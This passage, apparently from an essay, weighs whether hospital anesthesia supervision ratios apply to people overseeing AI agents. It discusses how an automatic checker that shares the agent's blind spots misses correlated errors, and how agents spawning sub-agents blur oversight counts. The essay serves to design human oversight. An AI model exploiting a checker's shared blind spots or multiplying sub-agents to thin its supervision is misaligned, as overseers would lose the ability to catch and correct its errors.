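But the 83 percent applies only to one kind of misbehavior, and a checker may miss the same errors the agent does. Suppose it misses 60 percent of the agent's errors for this reason and catches 83 percent of the rest. The rate for one person supervising 30 agents is then 1.24 percent, about the same as with six agents and no checker. Automatic checking is the best reason on this list for thinner human oversight, but how thin it can get depends on how often the checker and the agent are wrong about the same thing. A company can measure this by planting known errors, as it can to test human reviewers.

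### Whether to use hospital ratios anyway

The best argument for applying hospital ratios to AI agents is that hospitals are a favorable setting for thin supervision. A nurse anesthetist is fully trained, stays with one patient, has alarms, and can call a doctor who is minutes away. If patients still do somewhat worse when one anesthesiologist covers four of these nurses, we should not expect one person to cover 30 less predictable agents, with fewer safeguards, without worse results. Some of the hospital findings also depend very little on medicine. In any job, two workers can need the same supervisor at once, and a supervisor who waits for calls never hears about problems the workers fail to notice. A company that ignores these findings has only its employees' own sense of how many agents they can handle, which is poor evidence.

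The strongest argument against applying hospital ratios to AI agents is that a ratio doesn't measure the same thing in the two settings. An anesthesiologist covering four rooms with two-hour operations supervises two operations an hour. A person with four agents that each complete four tasks an hour oversees 16 tasks an hour. If the next model is twice as fast, that person will oversee 32 at the same 1:4 ratio. An agent can also start other agents to do parts of its work, so a company could describe the same arrangement as 1:1 or 1:10, depending on which agents it counts. Agents' errors also range in severity from a clumsy sentence to a lost database, whereas every patient in the anesthesia study was having major surgery.

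This objection rules out copying the number four. It weakens the argument from favorable conditions much less, at least for work in which mistakes are harmful and hard to undo. For easily corrected work, that argument is weak, and one person might reasonably oversee far more than four agents. A company can avoid part of the problem by counting tasks per hour of human review, and irreversible actions waiting for approval, instead of agents per person. Both figures rise when the agents switch to a faster model, even if the number of agents stays the same.
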